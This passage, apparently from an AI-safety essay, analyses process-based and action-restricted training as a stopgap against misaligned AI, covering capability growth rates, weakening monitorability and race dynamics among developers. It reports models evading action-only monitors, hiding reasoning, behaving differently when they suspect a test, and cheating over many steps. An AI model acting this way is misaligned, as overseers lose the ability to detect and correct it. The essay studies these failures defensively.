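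The table uses invented thresholds, with $U$ equal to 1.

| | Window opens | Safeguards fail | Doublings | If d is 3 months | If d is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 1 year |
| Restriction with k = 2 that raises F to 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 months | 2 years |
| Restriction with k = 2 that raises F to 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | Under 2 months | 7 months |

Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, but the restriction that raises F to 8 also halves usefulness, so the first doubling only makes up for that loss. The restriction is still worthwhile because it quadruples F. The restriction that raises F to 3 also halves usefulness, and it leaves a shorter window than ordinary training would.

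A developer could use ordinary training until ability reached 2 and restricted training from there to 8, which would give it all three doublings. But knowing when to switch is difficult. If ordinary training actually stopped being safe at 1.5 and $d$ were 12 months, the developer would switch about five months too late, and its model would keep whatever it had learned in that time.

Capability also rises in steps, from one model to the next. Karnofsky counts big, fast jumps in capability among the main uncertainties about whether developers can avoid misaligned AI. If three successive models had abilities of 1.5, 6 and 24, only the second would fall between 2 and 8. The first would be too weak to be useful under the restriction, and the third would be too capable for it, at three times the upper limit.

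### How fast AI is improving

METR has come closest to measuring $d$. It gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. METR first estimated that the length of task a model could complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models. A window of two doublings would last 14 months at the older rate and about seven at the newer one.

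In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Hacking ability has grown at a similar pace. Kumail Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months in May 2026, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months.

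Everyday work inside AI companies suggests slower progress than benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Naam thinks this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. Much alignment research can't be marked that way, so AI may take longer to become useful for it than benchmark trends imply.

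Pretraining loss shows the sharpest acceleration. It measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

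A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into doublings of ability, but it can suggest how soon new abilities might appear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

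The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and suspects that the drop reflects the results of that research arriving all at once. OpenAI also attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text.

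### When progress speeds up during the window

The formula holds only if $d$ stays constant. That is unlikely, because a system that can do alignment research can probably also help build its successor.

According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's research was changing quickly even though people still supervised it. However, this share doesn't measure ability, and it can't double twice more without passing 100%.

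METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research and development. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

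Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of AI progress in a single year. By the time it reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already.

Acceleration makes a restriction harder to justify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going from an ability of 1 to 2 takes six months, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ordinary training, which is safe from 1 to 2, has a window of six months. The restriction that is useful from 2 to 8 has a window of four and a half months (three plus one and a half). The restriction raises $F$ by twice as much as it needs to under the simple formula, but it still shortens the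 window because it replaces one slow doubling with two faster ones.

Stronger safeguards would add little time. Raising $F$ from 8 to 16 would add about three weeks, and raising it without limit would add about six. Making the restriction reduce usefulness less would add more, because the window would open during the slow period. A developer that switched from ordinary to restricted training at 2 would also have more time, ten and a half months in all.

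As AIs get faster, they might do more research in the last month of the window than in the first three, so calendar time understates what they could achieve. But process-based training relies on the judgment of human overseers, who don't speed up with the AIs. The UK AI Security Institute warned the prime minister on 30 November that AIs might soon produce more code and experiments than people can check, so companies would have to hand some of the checking to other AIs. It also listed factors that could slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and new training data.

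A short window would also leave little time to find out whether the method worked. If the window lasted only six months, a company that spent a year counting the bugs from two differently trained coding agents would get its answer too late to use it. It would need to run such tests before the window opened.

Even a few months might be enough if they gave people time to develop a better safeguard. Karnofsky imagines many rounds in which safe systems strengthen the world's defences and so gain time to build more advanced systems that are also safe. Each safeguard would then have to last only until the next one was ready.

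### Why one scale isn't enough

An AI's usefulness and its danger depend on different abilities, which don't have to improve at the same rate. To do alignment research, an AI has to choose good questions and interpret ambiguous results. To get past the safeguards, it might need to be good at hacking, misleading an overseer or planning without writing anything down.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found steady gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and weaker results on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI would need similar skills to do conceptual alignment research or to help an overseer judge that research.

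Suppose an AI's research judgment doubles every twelve months and its hacking ability doubles every four. It needs one more doubling of judgment to be useful and four more doublings of hacking ability to break out of its workspace. It becomes useful after 12 months and dangerous after 16, so the window lasts four months. If it needed two doublings of judgment instead of one, it would become dangerous eight months before it became useful, and there would be no window.

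Each kind of work therefore has its own window. AI is already useful enough for writing experiment code or searching for methods that raise a score, even if some restrictions slow it down. Nobody has shown that it is useful enough for deciding which threats matter or whether a new model is safe.

The usefulness lost to restrictions may also grow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found signs that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a coding test in which models have five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. A tightly restricted system might work under similar conditions. If most progress comes from learning to use more tools and more attempts, the restricted system's usefulness will grow more slowly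 than that of unrestricted systems, and $k$ will rise during the window.

### Signs that the safeguards are weakening

Nobody can measure $F$ directly, but some of the safeguards around current models are getting weaker. In May 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute predicted that many of the properties that oversight relies on would erode unless someone intervened. By December the institute had tested new models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

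*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's summary of its results, reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. They also more often evade a monitor that sees only their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

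These findings bear more directly on control measures than on process-based training, which needs only an overseer who can judge a proposal. They still matter for the stopgap because the chance of sudden betrayal depends partly on how much an AI can work out without leaving a record. A developer that keeps a model's private reasoning out of the reward also expects to be able to read that reasoning afterwards.

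More text doesn't always help the reader, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why, or published how many records the comparison included. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. An overseer in process-based training who reads an AI's explanation of its proposal could make the same mistake.

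Developers could look for $F$ by testing ever more capable models, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one test. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that such a suspicion had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the audits found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better, or by how much. If models do behave better when they suspect a test, a safeguard could pass every test and still fail in use.

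Random audits of real work may suffer less from this problem. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. The audits in Karnofsky's version of process-based training interrupt ordinary projects, so a model would have less reason to treat a given step as a test.

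Developers can also give up some performance to keep their models readable. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Choosing it means accepting a higher $k$ in return for a higher $F$, though nobody has measured whether $F$ rises enough to lengthen the window.

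### Whether there is a middle range

Early systems may be safe enough without the stopgap, and strongly superhuman ones may defeat it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 and meant it for AI with strongly superhuman abilities. Yet overseers would find such an AI hardest to judge, and it might only be able to take very short steps safely.

Farquhar and colleagues explain MONA's purpose by comparing the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary training can lead an AI to strategies outside that area, as it did with AlphaGo. Other researchers try to widen the area by giving overseers better tools, whereas MONA is meant to keep the AI within it.

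Developers need process-based and action-restricted training once people can no longer judge an AI's long plans, and it stops being sufficient once people can no longer judge single steps either. A single step is usually easier to judge than a hundred that work together, so there should be some range of ability between these two points.

That range might still be narrow. In the earlier example, ordinary training failed at 2 and the restriction at 8. If ordinary training stayed safe until 7, the restriction would add only a fifth of a doubling, or about five weeks with $d$ at six months. MONA can help if ordinary training fails because of multi-step reward hacking. But if the cause is a misgeneralized goal that both kinds of training produce, restricted systems could fail at about the same ability as ordinary ones, and the method would never be both needed and sufficient.

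Developers could widen the range by shortening the steps as AI improves. Suppose an overseer can judge 40 hours of an AI's work at once, and that amount halves each time the AI's ability doubles. After five doublings, she could judge 75 minutes of work at once. The restrictions would still be safe, but she would have to approve 32 times as many proposals for the same amount of work. The range would end when the steps she could judge became too short to be worth the trouble.

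Some evidence suggests that the window has begun. AIs already do useful alignment research on problems with clear scores, and in 2026 some cheated over many steps. Developers noticed the known cases, which suggests that ordinary training with good monitoring may still be enough. But they noticed partly because the models wrote down what they were doing. The more monitors miss, the sooner developers will need process-based training, even if models become no more inclined to cheat.

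Overseers can also still judge many individual steps, at least in coding and experimental work. For long coding and experimental projects, the middle range has probably begun or will begin soon. The case is weaker for conceptual research, where experienced researchers often disagree about a single proposal.

The window could end quickly. Christiano predicts in his Toronto lectures, which he and Wiblin published in November, that gains will come much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. OpenAI thinks a rapid succession of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. It expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

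OpenAI therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, defined partly by pretraining loss, and stay within them until they can monitor AI better. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. If rival developers all kept to such a limit, it could hold ability below $F$ for as long as the research took, however short $d$ had become.

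## Whether developers in a race would accept the cost

If every company kept to the same limit, none would fall behind in the race. But process-based training would more likely start with one company giving up some capability while the others gave up none. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought worried about this in 2022. They argued that process-based and outcome-based training are both "attractors", meaning that developers who build their systems one way find it hard to switch, and that outcome-based training is a much stronger attractor.

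### Why results tend to win

Suppose a company builds an AI business adviser from separate parts. One finds facts, another weighs the options and a third writes the recommendation. People understand what each part is for and can check it separately. The company also records the profit that follows from the advice, and it can nearly always raise that profit by adjusting all the parts together. But the first part may then start to select facts because they lead to more profitable recommendations, and people can no longer judge it on its own. To return to parts that people can check separately, the company would have to accept lower profits.

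Stuhlmüller and Byun thought a process-based system could resist this by having one part suggest changes to the system and another check the reasons. The checker would reject a change justified only by higher profits, because it would leave some part without a clear job. They admitted that this protects only one system at a time and requires a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear job and parts that don't.

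In a comment on their essay, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people running the system would include such a checker, since they would be under strong pressure to optimize the whole system for results. He thought process-based systems were more likely to win on price. A robot arm could use a general vision network and a general movement network, with many customers sharing the cost of training them, which might be much cheaper than training one network for one arm. But cheap, reusable parts wouldn't help the stopgap much, because a company can train each part on results.

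Someone replied to Vendrov that operators have commercial reasons to care about process, even if nobody is thinking about catastrophe. A system optimized only for results may fail in conditions its training didn't cover.

Stuhlmüller and Byun believed process-based systems were ahead in 2022, mainly because most software still used little machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had already replaced more structured designs. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and Stuhlmüller and Byun thought researchers there tended to prefer outcome-based training even where it worked worse.

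### What happened after 2022

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and within about a year similar training was standard practice across companies. Much of this training used mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer without anyone reading the steps.

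In a 2025 online discussion, one participant recalled that the safety community had once agreed to favor process-based over outcome-based reinforcement learning, and that this had been "a line of some kind". Shah disagreed. He remembered a handful of supporters at Google DeepMind but otherwise knew of no company where the idea had much backing. He couldn't speak for Anthropic, which had mentioned it in a published statement of its views on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a similar memory to Shah's, recalling that some safety researchers had tried to follow this approach but most hadn't. He expected process-based training to be uncompetitive.

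The history since 2022 is a poor test of whether developers would abandon the method under pressure, because hardly any of them had adopted it. Not all of its supporters objected to what the companies did, either. Shah said he would never have opposed outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers. His concern is its use on long tasks with no clear score, and in 2025 he saw some signs that companies would use it there too. He didn't consider the matter settled, since reasoning models had existed for only a year.

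Someone also asked Shah why companies weren't already using MONA if it could produce capable agents. He declined to speculate publicly, but said he could suggest improvements to any leading AI company, even if it cared only about capability. A company's failure to use a method is therefore only weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted that if early advanced systems caused trouble, the advantages of supervising process would become clear, and developers would switch to it for the most important uses if they knew how. When the trouble came in 2026, companies mostly responded by repairing tasks and adding tests, and few had any practice supervising process.

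### How much of a lead the delay uses up

A developer can use the stopgap and stay ahead of less careful rivals only if the delay it causes is shorter than the developer's lead. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its only rival. If restricted training halves the usefulness of its AI, and ability doubles every three months, the company has to wait three months longer for a system that can do the same work, but still gets it one month before the rival does.

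A month might be enough to patch some important security holes or prepare a demonstration of the danger, but probably not to develop a lasting replacement for the restrictions. Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, had at least six months. The margin is also easily lost, because if the delay turned out to be five months, the rival would be a month ahead.

This assumes that the restriction delays the company once, by three months, and doesn't slow it afterwards. If the restriction also made the company's research 20% slower, the company would lose another fifth of a month every month, and its remaining one-month lead would be gone in five months.

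With two rivals, the outcome depends largely on which of them also restricts its training. In the table, company A leads, B is one month behind A, and C is four months behind A. Restricted training delays any company that uses it by three months. The figures show the month in which each company has a useful system.

| Who restricts training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A alone | 3 | 1 | 4 |
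| A and B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If A restricts its training alone, B overtakes it with an unrestricted system. This is worse for A commercially, and also worse for safety unless B is careful in some other way. If A and B both restrict, A stays a month ahead of C, but B loses its lead and ties with C, so B has less reason to agree than A does. If all three agree to restrict, none loses its place, but any of them could gain three months by secretly going back to ordinary training.

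The real gaps between developers are not much larger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A three-month delay could therefore use up a company's whole lead over its American rivals but leave it three to nine months ahead of Chinese developers. On these figures, the American companies could safely delay together, but none could safely delay alone. However, the figures come from one of the competitors, which has also described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence.

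No agreement between companies could stop somebody from downloading an open-weight model and training it on results. The best open-weight models are Chinese, though, so they should trail the American frontier by at least as much as the best Chinese models do.

### What companies have given up so far

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, says the company would never have to keep this pledge because one rival would always refuse. The pledge is at least consistent with the table, where a company loses its place if it restricts alone but not if all the others restrict too.

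Anthropic has still accepted some delays on its own. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei said no incident had prompted. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

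These delays are of the same order as the three months in the example, but they are easier to accept than restricted training. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it internally, while restricted training leaves the company with only a weaker model. Anthropic can also end a delay whenever it likes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

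Outsiders can't check the delays either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The newsletter accepts that the company probably postponed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors.

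None of this involved training on approval. The closest measure is a new check that Anthropic makes before adopting major algorithmic advances, to see whether they are safe and whether they would make models harder to monitor. A company that makes such checks is at least prepared to reject an effective training method on these grounds.

### Ways to ease the pressure

In 2023, Paul Christiano made the best-developed case for a compromise. He wrote that the main purpose of technical safety work is to reduce how much people have to give up under a policy. It would be safer still to avoid both large models and process-based training and make do with weaker AI, but people would have to give up more. If a safer method weakens the AI less, an agreement to use it is easier to reach. The agreement is also more stable, because a company would gain less by breaking it. If the delay in the table were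 one month instead of three, a company that secretly returned to ordinary training would gain only a month.

Christiano preferred training smaller models on approval to building larger models that only imitate people. He thought the two training methods were about equally risky, but that smaller models limited opaque optimization. Another researcher in the discussion thought that replacing imitation with a new objective was more likely to cause problems than making the imitator bigger, although he thought neither was very likely to.

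Christiano also thought a limit on size would be much easier to enforce than a limit on method. A ban on reinforcement learning would leave many ways to produce the same cheating. A developer could train a model to predict which actions earn a high reward and then choose those actions, or train a model to imitate the best of its many attempts. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, whereas they could check a limit on size mostly by looking at computing power.

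Inspecting process-based training would be harder still. Two training runs could use the same model, computers and overseers, and differ only in how many earlier steps each reward affects. An inspector would have to read the training code and make sure nobody added a short round of outcome-based training at the end.

Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could do this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit some. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators everything they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Details of a training method are among the secrets a company would most want to keep.

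According to Diario TI, Amodei would rather have regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. His rule would catch a small model that became dangerous through better methods, which a cap would miss. But it requires reliable measurements of ability and safety, which are harder to get when models detect that they are being tested. The rule might encourage process-based training if regulators counted such training as an improvement in safety.

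Another of his proposals would fit the stopgap better. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, but they could use it for safety work immediately. If the rule applied to everyone, a company could spend the wait having a restricted system do alignment research and lose little ground to its rivals.

Sebastian Farquhar, the MONA paper's lead author, would like a coalition to form voluntarily behind a design that is good enough, rather than one that pushes capability as far as possible. People might back it if they were confident they would still get the benefits they want from AI. He calls this a hope and a gamble.

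Competition for recruits might even help a little. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Process-based training could spread this way if candidates asked for it, but it would be harder to spread than most safety practices because a rival can't easily see whether a company really uses it.

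### Whether a cheap stopgap would prolong the race

Making the stopgap less burdensome could also do harm, by giving developers a reason to continue when they ought to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary training carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, restricted training 10%, and stopping none. The stopgap then halves the risk if developers would have continued anyway, but adds a 10% risk if they would otherwise have stopped. It lowers the expected risk only if the chance that they would have continued without it is above 50%.

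That chance looks high at present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could turn competition into a race to the bottom. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. President Trump rejected even the slowdown and called the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

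The objection would become stronger if a ban became realistic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's whole strategy. He argues that building frontier models to set an example encourages others to race as well as to adopt Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

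Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A stopgap that seemed to work would make the company less likely to reach that conclusion, whether or not the restrictions were holding. This is a good reason to measure how well the method works before relying on it, but not to leave it undeveloped while the race continues anyway.

### What a law could require

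Most current American rules for frontier AI are voluntary. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Pressure for binding rules is growing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both numbers are below the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

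*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. According to the paper, none prescribes a method for training AI, but each could affect how much a developer gains from using a safer one.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the July version would have required companies to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, praised it for requiring adequate protection against catastrophic risk without writing a single testing method into law. That version would let a company present process-based training as part of its protection, but would give it no particular reason to. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

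Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This could encourage safer training if the independent bodies that assess models counted it in a model's favor. They might not, since tests of control measures don't take into account how developers trained the model. Requiring approval before release would also do little about models that a company uses only for its own research, where the stopgap would matter most.

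The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring something like the stopgap. It would let CAISI, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing frontier models. The oversight clause could mean that a person must approve each experiment an AI proposes, as in action-restricted training. A limit on resources such as computing power would resemble Christiano's limit on size. Neither measure would control what earns reward, so a company could have people approve every experiment and still train the AI on how the experiments turned out.

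The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Suppose a company expected restricted training to cost $200 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion payout by five percentage points. The expected saving of $250 million would make the method worth adopting even if no regulator asked for it. But liability would create no such incentive to avoid dishonest alignment research, because that research might harm nobody until a later model failed.

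Anthropic has promoted its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Few companies would change their training to stay below such a high threshold. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so the bill wouldn't cover an AI that quietly spoiled safety research.

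The timing of a law may matter more than its wording. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028. At METR's recent doubling time of about three and a half months, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in between. Any company that used restricted training in the meantime would give up some of its own lead.
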